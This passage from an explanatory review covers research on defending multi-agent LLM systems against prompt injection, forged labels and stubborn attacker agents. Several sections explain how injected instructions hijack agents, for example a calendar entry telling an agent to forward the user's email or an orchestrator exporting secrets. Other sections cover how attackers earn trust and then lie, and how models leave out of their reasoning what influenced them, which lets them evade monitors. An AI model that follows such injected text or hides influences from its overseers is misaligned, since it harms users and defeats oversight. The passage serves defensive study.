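Wang and Mannby also say that each product uses the cheaper sub-agent by default, which is out of date for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the built-in agent for searching files used to always run on Haiku. By July 2026, it used the main conversation's model, or Opus if that model was more expensive than Opus. Anthropic now gives user-defined sub-agents the main conversation's model by default too, but still suggests cheaper models such as Haiku to control costs, so users can still choose the risky arrangement. Wang and Mannby's results suggest that the current default would avoid most of the added errors.

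### When a label decides which agent to trust

An orchestrator may also have to choose among several sub-agents, and it often sees a label for each, such as the name of its model. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether false labels could sway this choice. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four sub-agents. One has a risky goal, such as ignoring the danger in a malicious add-on, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it has to authorize a sub-agent to do so. The researchers obtained 27,826 valid runs from 1,890 tasks and 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software.

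Some labels stated whether a sub-agent belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when these labels were true and in 74.6% when the researchers reversed them. The share of tasks in which the risky response decided what the system did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Mao and colleagues attribute the change to the labels, but in the examples they give, the models behind the labels also changed, so some of the effect may come from the models.

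The paper's most striking result is that orchestrators still followed the risky response 72.0% of the time on average after another sub-agent had contradicted it. This average covers only runs with such a contradiction. When orchestrators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. The paper lists 760 runs in which a risky sub-agent kept control after a contradiction, less than 3% of the total. Following a contradicted response also did not always lead to the most harm. Kimi-K2.6 followed the risky response every time it was contradicted, yet had one of the two lowest harm scores among the eight orchestrators running on the same software.

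Consulting more sub-agents had limited benefit. When all four sub-agents responded and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. The risk reached the final result in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterward.

Mao and colleagues tested two ways to counter false labels, using MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the final harm score still rose slightly in two of the programs. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the final harm score in all three, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. They argue that proof makes a label more credible to the orchestrator.

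### One agent that never changes its answer

An agent can also spread a false claim by repeating it in a discussion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, described this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people in a group influence one another:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

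Here b_i(t) is agent i's belief after round t, expressed as a probability for each possible answer, and s_i is its starting belief. The number γ_i measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting belief, α_i measures how firmly it holds to its current belief, and w_ij measures how much agent j influences it.

Suppose one agent never changes its answer, while the others give some weight to one another and keep no lasting attachment to their starting beliefs. The model predicts that the others will all eventually adopt the stubborn agent's answer, even if that agent has little influence in any single round. If the others do keep some attachment, the group settles on a mixture, and the stubborn agent's share of it depends on its position.

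That share is largest when the stubborn agent sits at the center and the others communicate only through it. For a group of N agents, it is then

1/N + ((N − 1)/N) ψ

where ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how open the other agents are to influence. With six agents and ψ at 0.5, the stubborn agent contributes 58% of the group's final average belief. If all six talk to one another and give each other equal weight, its share falls to 31%. If an honest agent holds the center and the stubborn one is at the edge, it falls to 23%.

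To test the predicted order, Abedini and colleagues ran groups of six agents through ten rounds of discussion on multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing tools. One agent, the attacker, had to keep defending a wrong answer. The attack success rate was roughly the share of honest agents that switched from the right answer to a wrong one. Averaged over six models, it was 65% with the attacker at the center, 33% when all the agents talked to one another and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

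An orchestrator sits at the center of such a network, so a hijacked orchestrator would do the most damage. Attacks from the edge, where sub-agents sit, worked least often. But the honest agents in these experiments all had the same question and could work out an answer before the discussion began. When only one sub-agent has read the files, the other agents have no answers of their own to compare with its report, which is why its errors passed through Wang and Mannby's chain almost every time.

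Abedini and colleagues also tested a defense based on trust scores. The system's owner gave the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers, scored each agent and told the others how much to trust it. With Qwen3-235B, this cut attack success from 22% to 3%. But when an attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then began to lie, attack success rose to 61%, because the other agents had been told to trust it. Continuing to check agents on a random fifth of later questions cut the rate to 8%. These checks were less effective with GPT-5 mini. Attack success was 19% without a defense, 83% when the attacker had first earned trust, and 35% when the checks continued.

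These scores depend on questions whose answers the owner already knows. The researchers note that an attacker might lie only about decisions the test questions do not cover. A travel agent could report every price in Porto correctly for months and still lie about one hotel's refund policy.

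## Checking whether an agent's reasoning has been redirected

An agent should change its plan when it learns something relevant, so a change of plan is not by itself evidence of hijacking. In the Porto example, a true report of an extra charge and a false report of a full hotel both lead the assistant to switch from the Alba to the Corvo, so comparing its plans before and after the message would not distinguish the true report from the false one.

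A useful check has to examine either whether the new step serves the user's request or what caused it. Researchers have tried this by looking at the agent's actions, its written reasoning, its model's activations, and what it does when they remove the suspect text and rerun the step.

### Comparing actions with the request

The simplest check is to give a model the user's request and the agent's next proposed action, and ask whether the action serves the request. This doesn't require access to the internals of the agent's model, and it can stop a bad action before it happens. Task Shield, a system from 2025, applies this test to each instruction and tool call.

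In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Task Shield on the AgentDojo tasks alongside their own defense. With Qwen3-Max as the agent, Task Shield cut average attack success from 33.22% to 5.66%. But it also stopped legitimate work, so the share of attacked tasks in which the agent completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's fell from 57.73% to 50.31%. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 85.57% to 76.29%. *APEX* (2026) reports a much larger drop in completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 88.66% to 43.30%. The size of the drop probably depends a good deal on the model that makes the judgment.

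*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) explains why such judgments are unreliable. The checker sees too little of the context that led to a step, and it has no firm definition of what counts as aligned with the request. For example, an orchestrator received the false error message that it could view a file only by running it. A checker that sees the request to show the file and the proposal to run it may reasonably conclude that running the file serves the request. Researchers have evaded such checks, including those run by advanced models.

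To fix this, Jha and colleagues propose a system called ControlValve. It generates a graph of which agents may call which others, writes rules for each call, and blocks any call that does not comply, so the decision no longer depends on whether a step sounds helpful. The weakness is that a task sometimes needs a call that nobody foresaw, and the system has to refuse it or relax the graph.

Comparing actions with the request also does little to catch false facts and altered criteria. If the assistant counts vouchers as refunds, the checker would have to know the Breva's actual policy to object to the booking. Rereading the original source is a better check for errors like this, as Wang and Mannby's experiments suggested.

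### Reading the written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor a chance to intervene. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much of the decision to obey an injected instruction is still open at that point. They replayed AgentDojo tasks exactly up to the step at which the agent first read the injected text, and then let the agent continue several times from there. If it always obeyed or always resisted, the outcome was settled when it read the text. If the runs differed, it decided later. They expressed this as the share of the variation in outcomes that was fixed at the moment of reading:

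V = Var_s[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Here s is the agent's situation when it reads the text, p(s) is its chance of obeying the text in that situation, and ȳ is how often it obeys overall. V is 1 if the situation fully determines whether the agent obeys, and 0 if the chance of obeying is the same in every situation.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with written reasoning turned off and 0.62 with it turned on, and the share of situations with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. With reasoning on, the decision formed gradually. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was still undecided, and the first 70% settled 62%. Reasoning lowered attack success for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it did not reliably make agents safer.

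Monitors differ in how well they use this text. To estimate the best possible performance, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway and had the agent finish it four times. Two weaker monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning, fell significantly short of that estimate in all 15 comparisons. Three stronger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in only 3 of 18. The researchers told these monitors which instruction the attacker had planted, which a monitor in real use would not know. Another monitor, which was not told, judged the agent's actions in the simulated continuations. With GPT-5 as the judge, it never fell significantly short. The researchers added the stronger monitors and the simulation after seeing the first results, so both findings need a fresh test.

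This kind of monitor can check only what the agent writes, and models often leave out what influenced them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave reasoning models hints about the answers to questions and checked whether the models mentioned them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. The 2026 paper's own keyword count, on open-weight models, found that 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged a hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A person who reads only the answers would miss most of these disclosures.

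Models are also less likely to disclose the influence of text that arrives through a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, a judge checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

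Their measure of hidden influence combines two rates:

hidden influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If half the answers followed the preference and 40% of those disclosed it, the rate of hidden influence would be 30% of runs. On every model, this rate was higher when the preference came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two by at most 7 points. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap on seven models, though in some cases only because they disclosed the influence of the user's message less often.

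Gema and colleagues also asked two other models to detect the influence from transcripts. Seeing the reasoning detectably helped GPT-5.6-Luna only when the preference came from the user, but it helped the older GPT-4o-mini with preferences from both users and tool results. These were ordinary preferences rather than attacks, and a model may adapt to its user without saying so. An injected command that changes the agent's next action might be easier to spot in the reasoning. Still, many attacks arrive through tool results, where the reasoning was least informative.

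Complete disclosure would not expose a false fact either, because an agent that believes one can still give an accurate account of its reasoning.

### Probing internal activations

A probe reads the model's hidden state, so it does not depend on what the agent writes. Role probes can measure which role a model assigns to a passage, and Dong and colleagues' probes detected injected instructions with high accuracy. But detecting an instruction is easier than predicting whether the agent will follow it.

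Jia and colleagues tested the harder task by comparing runs that began from the same situation, some of which obeyed and some of which resisted. Across five settings, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.07 below the text classifier's to 0.03 above it, although the researchers had expected probes to do better during the first 20% of the reasoning. The probes mostly detected how risky the situation was, which was the same for both groups of runs.

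For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, 62% of the variation in outcomes was fixed when the injected text arrived, so a probe that reads the hidden state only then could account for at most 62% of it.

The layout of a test can also make a probe look more useful than it is. In the usual layout, the newest tool result comes at the end of the context, and on banking tasks the probe approached its best accuracy only at the very end. When the researchers moved the list of tools to after the result, the probe approached its best accuracy 30% of the way through, but this early warning came from the rearrangement. In the usual layout, 29% of the successful banking attacks took effect in the same step that the agent read the text, which leaves almost no time to respond.

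Probes also require access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have that access, so it has to rely on the text and actions it can observe.

### Rerunning a step without the suspect text

Rerunning the agent without the suspect text directly tests whether that text influenced it. If the agent proposes the same action, the text was probably not the cause. MELON, a system from 2025, instead reruns the agent without the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same tool call, the retrieved content must have prompted it.

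AgentSentry, the defense that Zhang and colleagues built, does both. It stops the agent after each tool result and before the next action, saves the current state, and compares the agent's proposals under four conditions:

| | Original tool result | Cleaned tool result |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | What the agent now proposes | Whether it proposes the same without the suspect passages |
| Test question in place of the request | What the tool result itself seems to be asking for | Whether that disappears after cleaning |

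The test question is whether the tool result contains passages meant to direct the agent and, if so, which ones. Cleaning removes those passages and keeps the rest. The reruns don't carry out any real actions.

Two scores decide whether to raise an immediate alarm:

S_L = p(a | request, original) − p(a | request, cleaned)

S_M = p(b | test question, original) − p(b | test question, cleaned)

Here a is the action the agent is about to take, b is the action apparently requested in the tool result, and p is the share of reruns that produce the action. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are above zero. In the experiments each condition had one run, so an alarm meant that both actions appeared with the original text but not with the cleaned text. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text instead of stopping.

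In one test, a user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward the user's unread email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the event. Both proposals remained after the cleaning, so AgentSentry allowed them even though it had already found the instructions. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. That proposal did not remain after the cleaning, so AgentSentry blocked it, and the agent scheduled the lunch without reading or forwarding the email.

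AgentSentry also looks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, and for an action that matches one it flagged earlier. The check for gradual shifts matters when the final action looks correct. For example, an agent might send a report to the right person but include private material that it collected because of an instruction in an earlier tool result. In 48 longer tasks with attacks like this, 7 attacks succeeded against the full system and 43 succeeded without that check.

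### What AgentSentry achieved

The main evaluation used 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks for each of three models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max. No attack succeeded on any of them. With no successes in 949 attempts, the true rate for these attacks could still be as high as 0.39%. The results for Qwen3-Max show how AgentSentry compared with other checks:

| Check | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Interventions on harmless tasks |
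|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.22% | 57.73% | 0% |
| Task Shield | 5.66% | 50.31% | 12.37% |
| MELON | 1.67% | 41.10% | 14.43% |
| AttriGuard | 7.26% | 74.89% | 23.71% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 82.49% | 4.12% |

AttriGuard, from 2026, also uses reruns. It weakens any control the outside text might have over the agent and checks whether the agent still proposes each call. Across the three models, AgentSentry intervened on 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks, compared with 20.62% to 25.77% for AttriGuard.

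Much of AgentSentry's advantage comes from letting the agent continue its task after an alarm. On one set of 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92.32% with the full system and 55.36% when an alarm ended the task, and no attacks succeeded in either case.

AgentSentry did worse in harder tests. When attacks had to persist over as many as 24 steps, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened on 9 of 96 harmless tasks. The researchers also designed attacks to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked on an agent protected by AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, without giving any instruction.

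The reruns more than doubled the average time for harmless tasks, from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds, and the agent used about two and a half times as many tokens.

Two of the three models were old by 2026, and all the runs used settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible. That matters because Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same attack on a reasoning agent disagreed up to 35% of the time, so an action might vanish from a single rerun by chance, whether or not the suspect text had caused it. Zhang and colleagues allow for more reruns per condition, but these would take more compute, and they did not report how the results would change. The same variation affects benchmarks, most of which run each attack once. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, finding the more common outcome of a task with 90% confidence took 3 to 11 runs on three of the four AgentDojo task sets.

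### Influence does not settle authority

Even a perfect measurement of influence would not show whether the user authorized the agent's action. *APEX* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but does not supply her account number, so the agent has to look it up with a tool. The tool's result determines where the money goes, but the payment is authorized because the user chose Alice. If the result had led the agent to pay someone else, its influence would have been just as strong, but the payment would not have been authorized.

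In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 cases in which the agent took exactly the same authorized action but got one necessary detail either from the user or from a legitimate tool. For each case, they also made a version in which the action was unauthorized, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. They scored how much each action depended on the user's request and how much on outside text, following the published description of a defense called CausalArmor.

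Moving the detail from the user to the tool made the harmless action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. The unauthorized actions scored as more suspicious overall, so the measure detects a real difference. But on average, moving the detail changed the score more than replacing Alice with Mallory did. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the unauthorized actions would therefore also flag some legitimate ones.

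The researchers also ran the cases through AttriGuard, which blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. With only 24 cases, this difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions more often. It passes a call automatically if the agent still makes it in the rerun, and reviews the rest more closely. The review blocked a larger share of the unauthorized actions it checked, but 57.5% of all unauthorized actions passed automatically, compared with 29.2% of authorized ones.

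AttriGuard did better in complete tasks. In a separate test with 14 tasks and conflicting outside text, it reduced the rate of the unauthorized outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. An imperfect signal can still prevent a lot of harm, though it may also block legitimate work.

Ahad and colleagues did not test AgentSentry, which should handle Alice's payment better. It removes only passages that try to direct the agent, so her account number would stay in the cleaned text and the agent would still propose the payment in the rerun. This probably explains part of its lower rate of false alarms. But a false account number would also stay in the text, which is how the two remaining attacks in the adaptive test succeeded. Treating every influential fact as suspicious is not a good alternative, because it would obstruct ordinary work.

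*APEX* concludes that a system should work out what the user has authorized before the agent reads any outside text, then check later actions against that authorization. In the payment example, the record would list Alice as the recipient and the bank's directory as a permitted source for her number. An attacker who could change the directory would still succeed, because the user's request relies on the directory.

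### Tracing a fault from one agent to another

When several agents work together, the one that takes the harmful action may be honest and may have received the bad information from another honest agent. Checking only the last agent would not show where the problem began.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace and repair such a fault. It builds a graph where each point is one agent in one round of work, and lines show which earlier messages and states fed into it. A small network scores each agent's response for risk. Starting from the three riskiest points, a language model follows the lines and examines the messages, memories and tool results at each point. A second model classifies which points are harmful. PropGuard then corrects the earliest harmful points and reruns everything that depended on them.

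PropGuard was tested on groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini, with four communication layouts and three kinds of attack: prompt injection, tool attacks and memory poisoning. Depending on the setting, the attacks compromised 23.3% to 56.3% of agents without a defense and 5.0% to 21.0% with PropGuard. Tracing content through the connections between agents seems to help. Under tool attacks in a randomly connected group, 7.3% of agents were compromised with PropGuard, compared with 19.7% with Qwen3Guard, a model that judges content without tracing it.

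In one case, an attacker had poisoned the memories of some agents, but the first risk scores were highest for honest agents that the poisoned ones had misled. PropGuard's search followed the messages back and found all the poisoned agents. It also wrongly identified one honest agent as a source and regenerated its answer, which did no harm in this case.

In the experiments, PropGuard intervened after three rounds. That delay is fine for a discussion that ends in an answer, but rerunning the agents would not reverse a payment one of them had already made. PropGuard also needs each agent's messages, memory and tool results. An orchestrator that delegates through A2A does not have these for another company's remote agent, so the trace would end at that agent's reply.

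*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, a graph meant for investigating an incident after it happens. It records and links an agent's tools, prompts, stored memories, goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. An auditor finds a suspicious point, traces it back to its origin and forward to its effects, and then applies a written rule to classify the failure.

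In one demonstration, a planner worked with two other agents, and an attacker altered the goal in a message to one of them. The audit found that the goal in the message differed from the one the sender had recorded, and that the message had failed authentication. It then traced the false goal forward and found that the agent had adopted it and passed it on to the third agent. Each agent's later steps were consistent with the goal it had received, so checking those steps alone could have missed the change.

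Li and colleagues present four constructed scenarios and no detection rate, so their work shows what a complete record makes possible rather than how often an audit would succeed. They say that Agent-BOM is not a defense and that missing records can leave gaps in the trace. Like any written reasoning, the reasoning it stores can leave out something that influenced the model. A record of where each piece of text came from would be more dependable for finding such influences.

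### How many alarms would be real

A detector with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because hostile messages are usually rare. Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
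|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 | 97,907 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, about one in 22, are real. A reviewer who sees this many false alarms may well start to dismiss alerts without looking. Five hostile messages also go unflagged.

Catching more of the attacks would barely change this, because a detector that caught all 100 would still raise 1,998 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. AgentSentry's lowest rate was 2.06%, although it was measured per task rather than per message, on only 97 tasks.

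Benchmarks hide the problem because most of their cases are attacks. In the AgentSentry evaluation, 949 of the 1,046 cases for each model were attacks. If the same share of a company's messages (91%) were attacks, more than 99% of the alerts from the detector in the example would be correct.

If the system blocks every flagged message, the company loses 1,998 legitimate ones. Removing the suspect passage and continuing, as AgentSentry does, reduces the harm from a false alarm, provided the passage held nothing the task needed.

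Requiring a second detector to agree could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 90 hostile messages and 40 harmless ones, so roughly 70% of the remaining alerts would be real. But two detectors that both measure the influence of outside text would tend to flag the same legitimate payments to Alice, so the second should use different evidence, such as the user's own list of payees.

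## Checking where a message came from

Detectors that judge a message by its content or its effects raise false alarms, because useful messages also change an agent's plans. The origin of a message is a different kind of evidence. Suppose that in the Porto example, the assistant receives a message in the travel agent's name reporting that the Alba is full. There are four separate questions to ask about it:

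- Did the travel agent send it?
- Did anyone change it on the way?
- What sources did the travel agent rely on?
- Is the Alba really full?

Message signing answers the first two questions, and a provenance record helps with the third. Neither answers the fourth, because a known sender can be wrong or lie.

### How signing works

Signing normally uses a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one.

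1. The travel agent's software puts the message into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or in the order of fields do not affect the result.
2. It computes a signature from the message and the private key, then attaches the signature and an identifier for the key.
3. The assistant's software looks up the public key it has on record for the travel agent.
4. It puts the received message into the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has changed the message or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the software rejects the message.

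The programs around the two models do all of this. The travel agent's program normally signs whatever its model writes, and the assistant's program shows its model only messages that have passed the check.

A signature shows which key signed a message but not who owns that key, so the assistant also needs a reliable way to identify the owner. If its software accepted any key that arrived with a message, an impostor could sign the message with its own key and send that key along.

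Signatures also don't expire by themselves. An attacker can copy a genuine message and send it again later, which is called a replay, and the signature will still be valid. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends adding an expiry time and information that lets the receiver recognize a repeated message. The signature has to cover these additions, or the attacker could change them.

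### Four cases in the hotel example

An impostor might use the travel agent's name to send the false report that the Alba is full. The signature check would fail because the impostor doesn't have the travel agent's private key.

In the second case, the travel agent correctly reports that the Alba has rooms, but a relay between the two companies changes the message to say that it is full. The altered message no longer matches its signature. An encrypted connection would not prevent the change if the relay decrypts messages before passing them on.

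In a replay, an attacker resends a message that was once true. The Alba is full on Monday, and the travel agent signs a message reporting this. A guest cancels on Wednesday, and the attacker sends Monday's message again. The signature is still valid, but the message has expired or the assistant has already received it.

Last, the travel agent reads a web page with a forged notice that the Alba has ended free cancellation. It summarizes the page accurately and signs the summary. The signed summary is new, comes from the right sender and has not changed on the way, so it passes the checks that stopped the other three messages.

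| Case | Signature | Expiry time and message identifier | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor | Fails | Can pass | Unreliable, because the impostor wrote it |
| Altered message | Fails | Can pass | Can look normal |
| Replayed message | Passes | Fails | Looks normal |
| Honest summary of a poisoned page | Passes | Passes | Shows that the claim came from a web page |

The provenance record gives the assistant a reason to check the claim with the hotel, but it does not show that the claim is false. A travel agent that lied about both the hotel and its sources would pass every check in the table.

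### What signing achieved in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested message signing in a system that analyzes financial documents. The system had an orchestrator and five other agents, which retrieved filings, ran calculations, analyzed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Each message between agents carried a signature and a record of the agent that wrote it, the task it came from and the earlier contributors. Receiving agents set aside unsigned messages.

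The researchers tried 14 types of attack in four groups, with 50 attack texts for each type. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope. The researchers tested four defenses separately and together, and compared them with a system whose only protection was instructions in its prompts.

| Added defense | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulation of the orchestrator |
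|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing with provenance records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering of each agent's inputs and outputs | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing with provenance records cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. It made no difference to attacks through tool outputs, which succeeded most often. An attacker can still mislead an agent with a poisoned document, without forging a message from another agent.

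Signing added 3 milliseconds per message. A typical task had 15 messages and took 4.8 seconds, so signing would lengthen it by about 1%.

The success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each attack, Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three. They revised the attack texts to get past the protective instructions, but then used a fixed set. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the signatures and provenance records might succeed more often.

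Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The researchers describe signing as a defense against three of the four types of attack between agents. The fourth type, in which a long message pushes instructions out of the receiver's context, originally succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on it, the average for the group would be at least 7%. The reported average is lower, so signing must have reduced the fourth type too, which the researchers do not explain. They also give an overall attack success rate of 4.2% with all four defenses, but the results for the four groups imply about 3.2%.

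### A misled agent still has its key

Paul and Nandy attribute the improvement to the fact that injected instructions cannot forge valid signatures. That is true, but the attacker may not need to forge one. They assume an attacker who controls content that an agent reads but not the agent itself. If a poisoned filing gets the retrieval agent to repeat the attacker's instruction in its report, the agent's software will sign the report as usual, and the orchestrator will find a valid signature from the right agent.

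In one of their attack types, a compromised agent puts instructions in its output. This attack succeeded 36% of the time before they added signing, and a signature check alone should not have stopped it. Perhaps receivers rejected the messages because of the provenance records, or perhaps the researchers inserted attack messages without having the agent sign them. They do not say, and they tested signatures and provenance records only together. Their result is therefore better evidence of protection against outsiders who insert messages than against misled agents.

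The account check in Google's ADK repository had the same weakness, because the comment that called the powerful agent did come from the trusted account.

Storing the key more safely would not solve this. AG2's documentation recommends keeping the keys that sign Agent Cards in a secret store or a separate key management service. Doing the same for message keys would make them harder to steal, but a signing service would still sign the messages a misled agent submitted. Signatures do help after an incident, because investigators can use them to identify which agent's key signed the harmful message.

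### Telling the model who wrote a message

A simpler method is to put the sender's name in front of each message to mark it as coming from another agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this against instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. In the paper's simulated town of 50 agents, the instructions spread from one agent to all the others in about 11 turns.

Adding the sender's name reduced attack success by only 5% on its own. An attacker did not have to forge the name, because the models often obeyed the instructions even when the label correctly showed that another agent had written them.

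Names worked much better alongside other defenses. Attack success fell to 3% when the researchers also told agents never to modify the user's instructions. No attack succeeded when they combined names with a special symbol marking text from agents, although the symbol alone let 76% of attacks through. These tests used handwritten attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

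### Labels that follow the content

A provenance label can be more useful if software acts on it, so that the model doesn't have to. The usual rule is that an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

Suppose the travel agent's summary draws on both the Alba's booking system, which the assistant's developer trusts, and an untrusted public web page. The summary is then untrusted too, as is anything the assistant derives from it. The software can prevent untrusted content from triggering a payment.

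Under this rule, even the true report that the Alba adds €40 a night would be untrusted if it came from a web page, just like the forged notice. An agent that reads many web pages may soon produce only untrusted output, so the operator needs a way to approve particular facts.

The rule is fairly easy to apply in an ordinary program, which can record which inputs produced each output. It is harder to apply to a language model because the model writes new text. If the model writes "The Alba no longer offers free cancellation", the claim could have come from the booking system or the forged notice, and nothing in the sentence shows which. A label attached to the original page doesn't automatically carry over to the model's summary.

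The model could name its sources, but it may leave some out. In Wang and Mannby's main test, almost half of Haiku's reports did not mention that the forged record lacked provenance. The software could instead assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote. This keeps the warning in place when the model rephrases suspect text, but it also marks some outputs as untrusted that the text did not affect.

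### Keeping the record where agents cannot change it

In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) take this cautious approach with a method they call decode-time provenance binding. "Decode" here means extracting content concealed in a file, such as an instruction hidden in a company logo in an email. A scanner that checks only the email's text would miss the instruction, because it becomes readable only after a tool extracts it.

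The defense runs in the software that handles the agents' MCP calls:

1. When a tool on a list of extraction tools returns text, the software labels the text untrusted.
2. It signs the label with a key that no agent has. It also records the text, the tool and the inputs in a ledger that no agent can edit.
3. It marks the agent's context as having received untrusted content. When the agent passes that content to another agent through the same software, it marks the other agent's context too.
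4. When an agent requests a sensitive action, the software traces the action's inputs through the ledger and checks the agent's context. It blocks the action if either contains untrusted content that nobody has approved.

If an agent rephrases the hidden instruction and then requests an action, its context is still marked, so the new wording makes no difference.

In the most informative test, a hijacked orchestrator had a genuine "trusted" label from a harmless call that had read a configuration file. It attached this label to a request to export secrets and left out the extracted text that had prompted the request. A check that relied on the attached label allowed the export because the label's signature was valid. The full system blocked the export because the ledger showed that untrusted text had entered the context.

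The signatures were also necessary. When the researchers removed them, a separate system that could not check the ledger accepted a forged label. The signature proved that a label was genuine, but checking whether it was the relevant one required the ledger.

Yocam and colleagues also tried 24 attacks, which combined three ways of hiding an instruction with eight ways of writing it. All 24 succeeded without a defense, 15 succeeded against a keyword scanner, and none succeeded against the new method. The only model they used had half a billion parameters, but the decision to block an action did not depend on the model, so the result mainly confirms that the software applied its rule correctly. A simpler system with unsigned labels also stopped all 24, but an agent could defeat it by tampering with the labels.

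Signing and checking a label took about 17 microseconds, compared with 11 milliseconds for a tool call. Tracing a request through 100 linked records took 0.68 milliseconds.

The protection depends heavily on the list of extraction tools. When the researchers left a tool off the list, the software treated its output as trusted and the attack succeeded. Under the published rule, the output of an ordinary tool is trusted unless one of its inputs was untrusted. A poisoned plain-text web page could therefore get through unless the operator added the web reader to the list.

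A longer list would block more legitimate work. One of the three legitimate tasks tested was a payment that needed an invoice number from a scanned image. The software blocked the payment until an approval step marked that number as trusted. With the approval step, all three tasks succeeded, and the software still blocked an attack through the same tool.

The defense also cannot track text that an agent rephrases and sends through a channel the software does not handle, which could include a public comment like the one in the ADK repository. Because the defense blocks only actions, it might stop the assistant from making a payment but not from falsely telling the user that the Alba is full.

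### Labels on tools and labels on what they return

A label can also describe a tool accurately without giving the agent any information about the tool's latest response. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested labels of this kind in August as part of a defense for websites that offer tools to agents. The browser gives each script that registers a tool a credential that other scripts cannot forge. A script needs this credential to replace or remove the tool. This requirement cut the success of attacks by other scripts from 20 out of 20 to zero.

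The browser also gives each tool a trust label based on its credential, its declared purpose and its observed behavior. The researchers tested how well these labels protected agents from instructions in a tool's description or the content it returned.

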